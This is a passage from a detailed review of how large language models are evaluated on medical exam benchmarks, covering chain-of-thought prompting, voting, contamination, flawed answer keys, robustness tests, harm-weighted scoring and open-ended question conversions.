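These figures are hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper, in which the team asked the model 1,000 questions with the answer options in four different orders. Accuracy averaged 45.1% per order, close to the original score. If reordering really reduced accuracy by 20 points or more, that average should have been far lower. A marking error, such as failing to track which option each letter now stood for, could explain the discrepancy. A vote over the four orders scored 49.0%, about 4 points above the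 average for a single order. The model wrote no reasoning for these answers, so voting can help even without it.

For PubMedQA, the team cut the abstracts in half. In their table, MedGemma scored 13.8% with only the first half, 44.5% with only the last half, and 45.8% with the full text. In the discussion, the team reverses these results and advises developers to cut text from the end of documents. The table supports the opposite advice, as does a further test in which the score was 41.9% with only the results sentences and 28.9% with only the background sentences. Following the team's advice would tend to remove a study's findings and keep its introduction.

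### Model size and voting

A common explanation for the losses is that small models can't reason well enough to benefit. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula tested this with Google's Gemma 3 models at three sizes and the two MedGemma versions built on them. They don't describe any of their prompts as having exemplars, so comparing the first two columns of scores isolates the effect of written reasoning. The third column adds a vote over five chains. The scores are for the 7,663 mixed questions, with a margin of error of 1.2 points.

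| Model | Direct | One chain | Vote over five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 59.9% | 61.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.3% | 58.4% | 61.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 47.2% | 46.6% | 49.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.1% | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 34.6% | 27.7% | 27.3% |

Reasoning hurt the two smaller Gemma models and helped the largest. The paper places the turning point at around 8 billion parameters, but this is an assumption, because the team tested no models between 4 and 27 billion. The threshold also doesn't apply well to other models, since Llama 3.1 70B is far above it but gained nothing from reasoning in HEAD-QA v2.

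Voting helped most where single chains were already fairly good. It added 15 points to MedGemma 27B's score, but that gain is not typical. On 655 questions from Israeli specialist exams, the same vote added less than 3 points to that model's score, which is within the margin of error. Voting made no difference for Gemma 3 1B. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula estimate that a five-chain vote costs about 15 times as much as a direct answer, and a single chain about three times as much.

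Size also explains little of what happened on PubMedQA. The team gave all five models the 1,000 questions both with and without the abstracts.

| Model | Without abstract: direct | Without abstract: one chain | With abstract: direct | With abstract: one chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 43.3% | 35.3% | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.2% | 18.1% | 60.0% | 68.4% |
| MedGemma 4B | 33.4% | 24.2% | 73.1% | 56.2% |
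| Gemma 3 4B | 24.2% | 20.1% | 60.3% | 64.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.2% | 18.0% | 58.5% | 58.6% |

Reasoning lowered every model's score when the abstract was not provided. With the abstract, it raised three scores and left the 1B model's unchanged. Reasoning seems to work better when the model has evidence to reason about. However, several scores without the abstract are below the 33.3% expected from guessing, so part of those losses may reflect how often the models answered "maybe" or gave no usable answer.

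MedGemma 4B was the exception, losing 17 points when the prompt included the abstract. A vote over five reasoning chains brought its accuracy back to 74.3%. The researchers conclude that its chains were erratic rather than consistently wrong.

### Reasoning about real clinical text

Exam questions are shorter and tidier than patient records. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. They compared a prompt that asked for only the answer with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning first. Neither prompt included examples, and the team did not generate several answers and choose among them by vote.

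Of the 95 models, 82 scored lower with reasoning. GPT-4o fell by 3.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.6. Among the 13 models that improved, the largest gain was 2.2 points. The team rewrote the prompts in four ways for each task, reran four of the models, and got similar results, so the original wording probably didn't cause the drops.

Asking for reasoning raised the scores of the two 27-billion-parameter Google models on the mixed exam questions, by 3.1 points for Gemma 3 and 1.8 for MedGemma. On clinical text, it lowered their scores by 2.4 and 2.6 points respectively. The studies differ in prompts and marking, but the reversal suggests that the kind of task matters at least as much as the model.

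Some of these tasks don't call for reasoning. They ask the model to find every drug or event mentioned in a note and return them in a fixed format, or to write a summary, which the team scored by word overlap with a reference text. Because the overall score averages all the tasks, a fall in it is weaker evidence about diagnosis than about handling clinical text in general. Formatting may also have contributed to the fall. The team excluded some models from a later analysis because 10% or more of their replies with reasoning were invalid.

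When Wu and colleagues grouped models by ability, the stronger groups lost less accuracy on average, in a nearly perfect straight-line relationship (R² = 0.973). Individual models followed this trend much less closely. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 6.6 points despite ranking in the top fifth, while a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters gained the most.

The team also used software to pick out the medical concepts in each note and in the model's reasoning. Reasoning harmed accuracy less when the two sets overlapped more. Reasoning that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count. Both findings fit the idea that models lose track of information in dense notes, but they are correlations, and the team did not test whether keeping a model's reasoning closer to the note would improve its answers.

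For three tasks based on hospital records, the team used OpenAI's o3 to check the reasoning of four models for errors, and a clinician reviewed a sample of its judgments. o3 found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's reasoning chains and in 23% to 28% of the other three models' chains. Me-LLaMA, a medical model, also left out relevant facts in 87.8% of its chains. The clinician noticed that chains repeatedly treated a condition from the patient's past as a current one.

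### Do longer chains build up errors?

Each further step in a chain of reasoning is another chance to make a mistake. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe a case in which MedGemma recognised organophosphate poisoning and named atropine as the antidote, but then kept reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse. They examined 200 cases in which reasoning had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and found that 90.7% of the chains were longer than 500 characters. Without the same figure for successful chains, this is weak evidence that length caused the errors.

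Wu and colleagues made a better comparison. They sorted each model's replies into ten groups by length and scored the same items with and without reasoning. For GPT-4o, the relative loss with reasoning grew from about 5% in the shortest group to 15% in the longest. Scores without reasoning fell much less across the groups, so harder items can't explain all of the increase. But the models determined how long each chain of reasoning was, and they may have written more on items where their reasoning was already going badly.

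Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula set a minimum length for each chain of reasoning. They returned any shorter chain to the model with an instruction to keep reflecting, and repeated this until it was long enough. The effect depended on whether the model had the evidence.

| Model and questions | At least 128 tokens | At least 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B, mixed questions without context | 58.1% | 80.1% |
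| Gemma 3 1B, mixed questions without context | 37.1% | 46.2% |
| MedGemma 27B, PubMedQA with abstract | 76.1% | 70.1% |
| MedGemma 4B, PubMedQA with abstract | 75.2% | 63.8% |

With the abstract available, longer reasoning made the models worse. MedGemma 4B abandoned 13.2% of its initially correct answers as its reasoning continued. MedGemma 27B abandoned only 1.8% on the mixed questions, where longer reasoning helped a great deal. Errors can build up along a chain of reasoning, but length is not harmful in itself. Further reasoning is riskier for a model that has already read the right answer in an abstract than for one that has to recall it from training.

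The results for Gemma 3 1B also suggest that a small model can use reasoning. One ordinary chain lowered its accuracy from 34.6% to 27.7%, but 1,024 tokens raised it to 46.2%. The 128-token minimum, which the paper describes as roughly one ordinary pass, gave 37.1%. That is more than 9 points above the ordinary chain for little extra text, which suggests that the follow-up prompt also changed something else, perhaps how often the model finished with a clear answer.

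### Reasoning only where a question needs it

Another explanation is that many exam questions test recall, so written reasoning may only introduce distractions. MedGemma answered colchicine when asked directly which drug treats acute gout. When asked to reason, it identified colchicine as the drug for acute attacks but then raised concerns about side effects, and its recorded answer was allopurinol.

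Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason or Not to*, built a method on this idea. Their prompt has the model first decide whether a question needs reasoning, then write a chain of thought if it does or answer directly if it doesn't. They compared this with always prompting for reasoning, using two small open models.

| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B, always | Llama 3.1 8B, selective | Qwen2.5 7B, always | Qwen2.5 7B, selective |
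|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadQA, 244 questions | 70.9% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 71.7% |
| MedMCQA | 58.3% | 56.7% | 52.5% | 52.7% |
| MedQA | 64.7% | 64.0% | 57.1% | 54.6% |
| PubMedQA | 74.8% | 72.8% | 73.2% | 72.8% |

Selective reasoning was slightly less accurate in six of the eight comparisons. The only sizeable gain, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 8.7%, comes from 14 questions on the smallest test set. The method's main advantage is efficiency. It cut running time by 13% to 45%, and on PubMedQA it nearly halved the amount of text Qwen wrote, but Llama wrote slightly more on two of the test sets.

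The experiment doesn't show that the models can distinguish recall questions from reasoning questions, because Zhan and colleagues give no scores for answering every question directly. Direct answers throughout might have been just as accurate, with even less generated text. A proper test would sort the questions into recall and reasoning beforehand and compare both prompts on each group, which none of the studies above did.

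The results by test set only partly fit the recall explanation. InstructGPT's accuracy fell on MedMCQA, which has many recall questions, and stayed about the same on MedQA. But it fell most on PubMedQA, which depends least on recall.

Zhan and colleagues also asked Qwen for reasoning chains of fixed lengths from 100 to 600 words. Accuracy peaked at roughly 200 to 300 words and then declined.

### Exemplars and cues for reasoning models

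Reasoning models need neither exemplars nor a cue to start a chain of thought. In *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), Nori and colleagues found that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did better on medical exam questions with a simple prompt than GPT-4 had done with the whole Medprompt procedure. Adding exemplars made o1-preview less accurate. Voting could still help, but it was expensive.

Wu and colleagues' tests on clinical text included several reasoning models from 2025. Explicitly asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered scores by 2.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.0 point for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next 80B. These models had already learned to reason before answering, and the added request seems to have interfered with that reasoning.

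In their results, reasoning that a model had been trained to produce also helped on the same clinical tasks where asking for reasoning in the prompt did not. Some Qwen3 models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. With the mode off, Qwen3 8B scored 33.9% on the direct prompt and 33.3% when the prompt asked for reasoning. With the mode on, it scored 40.0% on the direct prompt. The other Qwen3 models with this switch scored roughly 2 to 5 points higher on the direct prompt with the mode on.

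There is much less evidence on exemplars for reasoning models. Wu and colleagues gave none, and the 2025 and 2026 studies that did use exemplars tested models without trained reasoning. The o1-preview result is almost two years old, and OpenAI has replaced that model several times. The result gives developers a reason to try a plain prompt first, but it doesn't show whether exemplars would help or harm a leading 2026 model.

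## What does a high score on a medical exam benchmark show?

A high score shows that a model chose the answer marked correct on most of the questions, but not how it arrived at those answers or how dangerous its remaining mistakes would be. These gaps matter more in 2026 than in 2022 because leading models miss so few exam questions that their scores barely differ.

BioMedLM, a model trained on biomedical literature, scored 50.3% on MedQA in December 2022, according to *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% in June 2023, and GPT-4 later passed 90%. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) describes language models' scores on licensing exams as near-perfect. Results outside the United States are similar. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four reasoning models from 2025 scored between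 95.6% (Grok-4) and 97.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam, with no significant difference between any two. On MedQA, the standard error at 95% accuracy is 0.6 points, so a one-point lead can easily be due to chance.

Researchers have responded with harder tests. MedXpertQA, from 2025, has specialist-level questions, and its text questions have ten options, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 10%. Other researchers have built tests that don't use exam questions, such as BRIDGE, which draws on text from health records, case reports and consultations. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports in *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) that top models score about 92 on medical exams but 44.8% on BRIDGE. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since tasks built on clinical notes can require much more than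 choosing from a list of answers.

### Contamination

The MedQA questions and answers have been free to download for years, and developers train their models largely on text from the web. A model's training data may therefore include test questions with their answers, in which case the model can reproduce an answer without working it out.

A calculation shows how much of a high score memorisation could explain. If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the test and answers the rest with accuracy a, its score is s = c + (1 − c)a, so a = (s − c)/(1 − c). If a model scores 95% and has memorised 30% of the test, its accuracy on the rest is about 93%. If it has memorised half, its accuracy on the rest is 90%. A model that would otherwise score 60%, roughly the human pass mark, would need to have memorised 87.5% of the test to reach 95%.

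Recent exams help check whether models have memorised the questions. The Japanese study used the 2019 and 2025 exams, and the 2025 exam took place only months before the four models came out. Grok-4, the weakest of them, missed about 35 of the 793 questions. Each exam has about 400 questions, so even if all 35 misses were on the 2025 exam, Grok-4 would have scored about 91% on it. Memorisation could explain that score only if the questions had spread online and into the training data very quickly.

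Even when an exam is new, a model trained on thousands of practice questions may recognise the types of question, because examiners return to the same clinical themes. This familiarity is milder than having seen the questions themselves, and students prepare for exams the same way. It becomes a problem when a patient's case starts like a familiar one and then departs from it.

Some researchers now design benchmarks to avoid questions that models may have seen in training. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents MedEvalArena, which lets researchers generate new questions when the old ones may have leaked into training data. Yan and colleagues describe LiveMedBench, cited in *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), as free of contamination.

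### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

Some questions have the wrong answer in the key, some have several defensible answers, and some leave out a fact needed to answer them. When Google evaluated its Med-Gemini models in 2024, clinicians rechecked the MedQA test questions and judged 7.4% of them unfit for reasons like these.

The clinicians rejected about 94 questions, but a model that scores 95% gets only about 64 wrong, so it must have matched the key on at least 30 of the rejected questions. Some of those matches could be luck, or a sensible guess at what the examiner wanted. But when the key is wrong, a model that matches it has either made the same mistake or memorised the answer. Beyond a certain point, a higher MedQA score may therefore reflect contamination rather than better medical knowledge.

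Candidates in official exams can expose such faults by challenging questions. For HEAD-QA v2, Correa-Guillén and colleagues removed every question without an official answer from the Spanish health ministry, because these were disputed or withdrawn. The mock exams that supplied part of MedQA may never have gone through a public challenge.

### Clues in the answer options

Answer options contain information that no patient provides, and even their order can help a model. Correa-Guillén and colleagues point out that examiners tend to avoid putting the correct answer first or last, and some studies have found that language models slightly favour the middle options. This preference can raise a model's score without any medical knowledge, though the imbalance in answer positions is minor in the Spanish exams.

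The content of the options is usually a better clue. A model that can rule out two wrong options out of four has a 50% chance of guessing the answer, even if it would not have produced that answer without seeing the options.

Gu, Fu and colleagues tested six leading models on six medical benchmarks in *The illusion of readiness* (2025). The models often still chose the correct answer without key inputs such as images. A model that answers a question about a scan without the scan has to rely on the wording, the options or its memory. Trivial changes to the prompt also made models switch answers.

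### Replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". In their published example, it replaced "Reassurance". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, which left 68 questions. Six models answered the original and modified versions of these questions with a chain-of-thought prompt and no exemplars.

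| Model | Original questions | Modified questions | Correct answers lost, of 68 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 6 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 11 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 18 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 23 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 25 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 26 | 38.2 |

All six models did worse, and the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. The paper's text names the wrong model for three of the drops, but the counts in its table are consistent. The confidence intervals are more doubtful because every limit is a multiple of 1/74, not 1/68, so the team may have calculated them on an earlier set of 74 questions. This problem hardly matters for the four largest drops, but it matters more for DeepSeek-R1, whose loss of six answers is much closer to what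 chance could produce.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should be equally accurate on both versions, because they require the same clinical reasoning. Such a model would work out that the patient needs only reassurance, see that no option offers this, and choose "None of the other answers". They conclude that the models rely on pattern matching, picking options that resemble familiar answers.

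But the modified question may be harder even for someone who reasons well. MedQA often asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, which a candidate can find by comparing the options. To choose "None of the other answers", the candidate has to reject all three remaining options outright. Suppose a model that has memorised no answers correctly rejects each wrong option with probability r, independently of the others. It would then choose correctly with probability r³, which is 73% at r = 0.9 and 42% at r = 0.75. The second score is about the same as Llama 3.3 70B's.

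A model trained on exam material will rarely have seen "none of the above" as the correct answer, because guides to writing exam questions discourage it. This could lower the scores further. A model that avoids the option for this reason is pattern matching, but the pattern is specific to exams and wouldn't affect advice to a patient who has no list of options.

Two tests that the study did not include would help to separate these explanations. Doctors could answer the same 68 modified questions. If their scores also fell by 20 or 30 points, the new option itself would be the likely cause. The models could also answer each question without any options. If a model suggests reassurance on its own but then rejects "None of the other answers", it has trouble with the format rather than the medicine.

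The reasoning models' smaller losses fit both explanations, because a longer chain of thought gives a model more room to check the options one at a time. Still, the study shows that high scores in early 2025 depended heavily on the correct answer being among the options. A doctor who asks a model about four suspected diagnoses can't be sure that one of them is right.

### Misspelt, reworded and incomplete questions

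Other researchers have changed the question and left the options alone. In MedFuzz, a Microsoft method from 2024, one language model adds misleading patient details to a MedQA question. The details are meant to change a second model's answer without changing the correct one. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a more recent study by Pan and colleagues, in which 94% of previously correct answers failed dynamic robustness tests. Tests that search for failures show how easily someone can find wording that makes a model answer wrongly, but not how often ordinary wording does.

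Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, studied how models handle ordinary mistakes in their input. They introduced typing errors, replaced words with homophones (such as "decease" for "disease") and deleted words, each at three levels of severity. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older biomedical model, on three tasks: classifying the emotion in tweets, identifying the condition in a medical abstract, and answering questions about a patient's note. Their prompts had five exemplars and asked for a short justification.

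Across 270 comparisons with the unaltered text, performance rose in 38, fell by less than 5% in 113, fell by between 5% and 50% in 104, and fell by more than half in 15. Twelve of those 15 involved the GPT model. The team calls this notable robustness, which is fair for the smaller alterations, but 44% of the comparisons showed a loss of more than 5%.

Deleting words lowered performance the most. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how a drug affected a patient's "scleral icterus", a yellowing of the whites of the eyes. Deleting "icterus" leaves only "scleral", and a doctor would also struggle to answer the question. Part of the drop in performance therefore reflects missing information rather than a failure to read imperfect text.

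The questions about patients' notes are the closest to medical question answering. Performance improved or stayed stable in 37 of those 54 comparisons and did not fall by more than half in any of them. However, the score measured word overlap with a reference answer, which can stay high even when one wrong word reverses the medical meaning. None of the three tasks used exam questions, so the study can't show how much the same mistakes would lower a MedQA score.

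### Cases that come with every fact

In an exam case, someone has already taken the history, ordered the tests and left out most of the irrelevant details. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) contrasts this with triage, the first decision about how urgently a patient needs care. In triage, the history is sparse and still changing, and the patient may not mention everything. Whoever is assessing the patient must decide what to ask next and when to stop.

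Models appear to be weakest at the open-ended start of a case. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested models on clinical reasoning beyond the final answer. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that they were good at naming a diagnosis once the data were complete but struggled at this early stage. On the study's overall measure, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the top score of 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest, 64%. Patients who type in their own symptoms are also at this early stage, and the University of Oxford (2026) reports that models that excel at standardised tests still pose risks to them.

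A **script concordance test** measures how a clinician revises a judgement as facts arrive, which is one of the skills that a question presenting a complete case doesn't test. For each question, candidates read a short scenario, a hypothesis and a new finding, then rate how much the finding should raise or lower belief in the hypothesis, usually on a five-point scale from −2 to +2.

A panel of doctors answers first, and candidates earn credit according to how many panel members agree with them, so more than one answer can earn credit. Suppose a woman is suddenly short of breath, the hypothesis is a blood clot in the lung, and the new finding is that she took a long flight two days ago. Of ten panel members, six choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. Under the usual scoring, +1 earns a full point, +2 earns 3/6 of a point, 0 earns 1/6, and the negative answers earn nothing. Unlike a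 multiple-choice diagnosis question, this scoring can penalise a model for moving too far in the right direction.

Researchers have adapted the test for language models, using 750 questions from ten medical datasets. According to *ER-Reason* (2025), the models consistently did worse than expert clinicians. One weakness is that the test rewards agreement with a panel, which can be very small or share a mistake. *ER-Reason* itself used only three emergency physicians because of the expertise and work involved. On a panel that small, one doctor's change of mind can raise an answer's score from half a point to a full point.

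### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

In *The evaluation illusion of large language models in medicine*, Agrawal, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute misleading results to the choice of data, tasks and metrics. They call for evaluations that account for where a model will be used, and for researchers to be more open about how they test models.

Other work illustrates the choices of data, tasks and metrics. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites a finding that only 5% of studies use real patient data. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* divides medical uses into five categories, including decision support, writing notes and communicating with patients. Multiple-choice exams are relevant mostly to decision support. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*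 criticises aggregate accuracy for treating all errors alike.

The choice of metric can reverse a ranking of models. In *Performance stability despite iteration*, a study of Chinese licensing exams, two senior clinicians rated each wrong answer as high-risk or low-risk. An error was high-risk if it could directly affect a patient's safety or treatment, for example by overlooking an allergy or mishandling an emergency, and low-risk otherwise. Suppose three models each answer 1,000 questions, and a high-risk error does 20 times as much harm as a low-risk one.

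| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Low-risk errors | 45 | 20 | 5 |
| High-risk errors | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Total harm | 45 + 5 × 20 = 145 | 20 + 30 × 20 = 620 | 5 + 25 × 20 = 505 |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but B's expected harm is more than four times A's. Model C is the most accurate, but its expected harm is still more than three times A's. The weight of 20 is arbitrary, but B would have higher expected harm than A at any weight above 1, and C would at any weight above 2.

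An exam may devote as many questions to a rare disease as to a common one, so even this calculation isn't enough to estimate harm in a particular clinic. A researcher would also have to weight each kind of error by how often patients there come in with that problem.

NOHARM, a benchmark of cases that primary-care doctors referred to specialists, directly measures the severity of errors. Experts made 12,747 judgements about possible actions in these cases. *No-Harm-Jury* reports that the tested systems' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Multiple-choice exams are poorly suited to finding omissions because the options usually include the action a model might forget.

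Ten board-certified internal medicine physicians worked through some of the NOHARM cases without AI. According to the trade site PPC Land, the strongest model scored 9.7 points higher on safety than the physicians, who scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. This range between models is a better reason for caution than the worst figure alone.

Evidence from clinics is also mixed. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* discusses a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which a model's guidance followed local guidelines in 99% of cases. It argues that this average hid serious failures, which the clinicians did not reliably catch. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* describes a more encouraging trial of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with access to a GPT-4o-based tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors,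 and the trial found no case where the AI's advice caused harm. But short-term patient-reported outcomes did not differ significantly. Because a tool can reduce the total number of errors and still cause a few serious ones, researchers need to report the serious errors as well as the total.

### What exam questions are still good for

Exam questions remain popular for practical reasons. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* considers them inadequate for predicting clinical performance, but acknowledges that they are readily available, standardised and easy to score. Two teams using the same answer key will agree on whether a multiple-choice answer is correct, while human graders can disagree about free-text answers. Expert grading also takes more work: NOHARM required thousands of expert judgements. *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine* adds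 that shared benchmarks let researchers compare models under consistent conditions.

Exam scores also give some indication of how well a model does clinical work. Kim and Yoon (2025) gathered 702 clinical evaluations of 85 language models from 168 studies and compared them with the same models' scores on benchmarks such as MedQA and PubMedQA. The rank correlation was 0.59, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. The benchmarks correlated much more strongly with one another, so a second exam score adds little information about what the first one missed. A correlation across 85 models also doesn't show that exams can rank the top few, whose scores are nearly equal. The correlation is a better reason to rule out a low-scoring model than to trust a high-scoring one.

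Exam questions are also useful for comparing two prompts on the same model, because some of their faults affect both prompts alike. If the model has memorised a share c of the answers and gives them under either prompt, a difference of d points on the other questions becomes (1 − c)d points on the whole exam. This kind of contamination understates the better prompt's advantage but doesn't reverse the ranking. A high starting score is a bigger obstacle, because a model that already scores 95% can gain at most five points from a better prompt, and some of those points may depend on matching errors in the answer key.

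## What changes when the answer options are removed?

Doctors don't get a list of possible answers with each patient, so researchers have removed the options from exam questions and asked models to answer in their own words. Most recent models then give the expected answer much less often. *Few shot chain-of-thought driven reasoning to prompt LLMs* (Nachane, Gramopadhye and colleagues, 2024) appears to show the opposite, since graders approved 83% of the open answers from a small Llama-2 model that got only 41% of multiple-choice exam questions right. Much of that gap probably comes from the marking, because graders have to use their judgement when there is no letter to check.

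### How exam questions became open ones

The team built its dataset, MedQA-Open, by deleting the options from MedQA questions and rewording what was left. In one question, a 49-year-old man with high blood pressure has muscle cramps and weakness four weeks after starting hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic that can lower potassium. The original asks which of four drugs, if added, would most likely have prevented this: torsemide, nifedipine, eplerenone or hydralazine. The open version asks "which medication" would have done so. The answer to both is eplerenone, a diuretic that helps the body keep potassium.

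Eplerenone is the only one of the four drugs that would reduce his potassium loss. Without the list, a doctor could just as reasonably name spironolactone, amiloride or a potassium supplement. The question also mentions an ECG that the text-only dataset doesn't include. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar conversion of MedQA, used to train a recent model, which excluded questions that need a missing ECG or image, ask for an exception, or have no determinable answer without the options. The hydrochlorothiazide question might be excluded under these rules, both because its ECG is missing and because it has several reasonable answers without the options.

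Some conversions changed the question so much that the reference answer no longer fits. In one, a 16-year-old footballer has injured a knee ligament, and the original question asks for an anatomical feature of that ligament. The open version asks what immediate treatment he needs, but the reference answer is still "Runs posteriorly from the medial femoral condyle". The accompanying explanation gives a diagnosis of shin splints and recommends rest and ice, then ends with that phrase. Another open question asks what lung condition a man has, but the reference answer describes how his lungs exchange gas instead of naming pulmonary oedema. These are two of the three conversions shown in the paper's appendix, although the paper describes the dataset's explanations as clinician-approved.

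Nachane and colleagues also collected 25 questions that practising doctors based on patients they had seen. These questions never had exam options, and some of the answers list several acceptable treatments.

### The eliminative prompt and ClinicR

The team compared two prompts with five exemplars each. One, the eliminative prompt, adapts the exam prompt of Liévin and colleagues, whose exemplars mostly consider the options one by one. For open questions, the team removed the option letters but left the drug names in the reasoning. The reasoning in the hydrochlorothiazide exemplar therefore still rules out torsemide and nifedipine, which no longer appear in the question. This exemplar also keeps a mistake from the original. It explains that eplerenone preserves potassium, then calls it "a potent vasodilator" that would not help, but still gives eplerenone as the answer. The vasodilator description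 belongs to hydralazine.

ClinicR's exemplars, written by medical professionals, instead go through the findings one at a time and revise a list of possible diagnoses, as a doctor might while learning about a patient. One exemplar is about a 32-year-old man who has had a seizure.

| Finding | What the exemplar infers |
|---|---|
| No earlier seizures | A long-standing neurological problem is less likely |
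| A nosebleed that took 30 minutes to stop | He may have a clotting problem |
| Fever with a seizure | He may have meningitis |
| The neck is not stiff | Meningitis is less likely |
| Small bleeds in the skin, few platelets | A clotting problem is more likely |
| Raised bilirubin, low haemoglobin, fragmented red cells | His red blood cells are breaking up |
| All findings together | Thrombocytopenic purpura, which calls for plasma exchange |

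The two prompts differ in their style of reasoning, but they also use different cases, and only ClinicR includes instructions to rely on the given history and stay within 200 words. Any of these could cause a difference in results.

One of ClinicR's exemplars also pairs a question with reasoning about a different patient. The question is about a 67-year-old man with red urine, fever and a rash, but the reasoning is about a man with liver cirrhosis and ends by recommending nadolol. ClinicR did well in the tests despite this.

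### Generating several answers and choosing one

Nachane and colleagues noticed that when the model got an open question wrong, one of four sampled answers was often right, so they designed a "forward-backward" method to use this.

In the forward step, the model uses ClinicR to produce ten different answers. Software removes answers with very similar wording and keeps the four to which the model assigns the highest probability. In the backward step, the model receives the question again with those four answers as options and chooses one using the exam version of the eliminative prompt. The method turns an open question back into a multiple-choice one, with options generated by the model. Its accuracy is the chance that a correct answer is among the four multiplied by the chance that the model then picks it. If these chances were 80% and 70%, the method would be right 56% of the time.

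The team also tried replacing the eliminative prompt with a verifier, a second model that scores each candidate answer and its reasoning. They then chose the answer with the highest score. To train the verifier, they turned each exam question into four examples, one per option, and labelled the correct option 1 and the others 0. A language model wrote the reasoning for each example after being told that the example's option was correct, even when it wasn't.

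In one training question, a 67-year-old woman has urinary incontinence. The argument for a wrong option includes the false claim that lisinopril is a diuretic, so the verifier could learn to give such claims a low score. But the argument for the correct option gives a spinal cord injury or multiple sclerosis as the cause of her numb legs, although she takes metformin and insulin and diabetic nerve damage is the obvious explanation. Training on this argument rewards weak reasoning too. The verifier's training questions and the open test questions both came from MedQA, so its training data may also have included some of the test questions with their answers. The paper doesn't mention keeping the two sets separate.

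### Results on Llama-2

The team tested the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023. The exam columns below show accuracy on the 1,273 MedQA test questions. The other columns show how often graders approved the answers to 500 random MedQA-Open questions and to the 25 doctors' cases.

| Method | Exam, 7B | Exam, 70B | Open, 7B | Open, 70B | Cases, 7B | Cases, 70B |
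|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminative | 41% | 52% | 56% | 84% | 90% | 86% |
| ClinicR | 40.6% | 50% | 83% | 87% | 88% | 82% |
| ClinicR, then eliminative choice | – | – | 81% | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| ClinicR, then verifier | – | – | 87% | 87% | 90% | 82% |

With answer options, the two prompts were about equally accurate. Without them, ClinicR did far better than the other prompt when used with the small model. Two graders marked each batch of 100 questions, and ClinicR scored higher in nine of the ten resulting sets of marks. With the large model, it scored higher in four of eight sets, lower in three and the same in one, so its three-point advantage could easily be due to chance. The verifier added four points for the small model and nothing for the large one.

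The eliminative prompt scored slightly higher on the doctors' cases, but there were only 25, so each case is worth four percentage points. Each score averages two graders' judgments, so the two-point difference for the small model is equivalent to one grader changing their mind about one answer. The graders differed from each other by much more than that with the large model and ClinicR, where one approved 92% of the answers and the other 72%.

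### Why was approval twice as high as exam accuracy?

Nachane and colleagues suggest that the exam's wrong options mislead the model. Examiners write these distractors to tempt students, and a model that would have named the right disease on its own might choose one of them instead. Without the distractors, it can consider any diagnosis that fits.

This may happen on some questions, but the options also help, because one of them is the correct answer. A model that knew 21% of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest would score 41%, the same as the small Llama-2 model. Without the options, it would score about 21%.

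Lenient marking is a better explanation. The graders were eight final-year medical students, whom the paper also calls medical experts. They gave each response a single rating for its reasoning and answer together:

- **Agree** covered a perfect response, or a mostly correct one with one or two minor mistakes.
- **Neutral** covered a response with missing information, or one that the student couldn't judge.
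- **Disagree** covered an incorrect response, even if parts of it were right.

The instructions describe a spreadsheet with the question, four responses in shuffled order and a rating box after each. They don't mention a column for the correct answer, so the students apparently rated the responses from their own knowledge.

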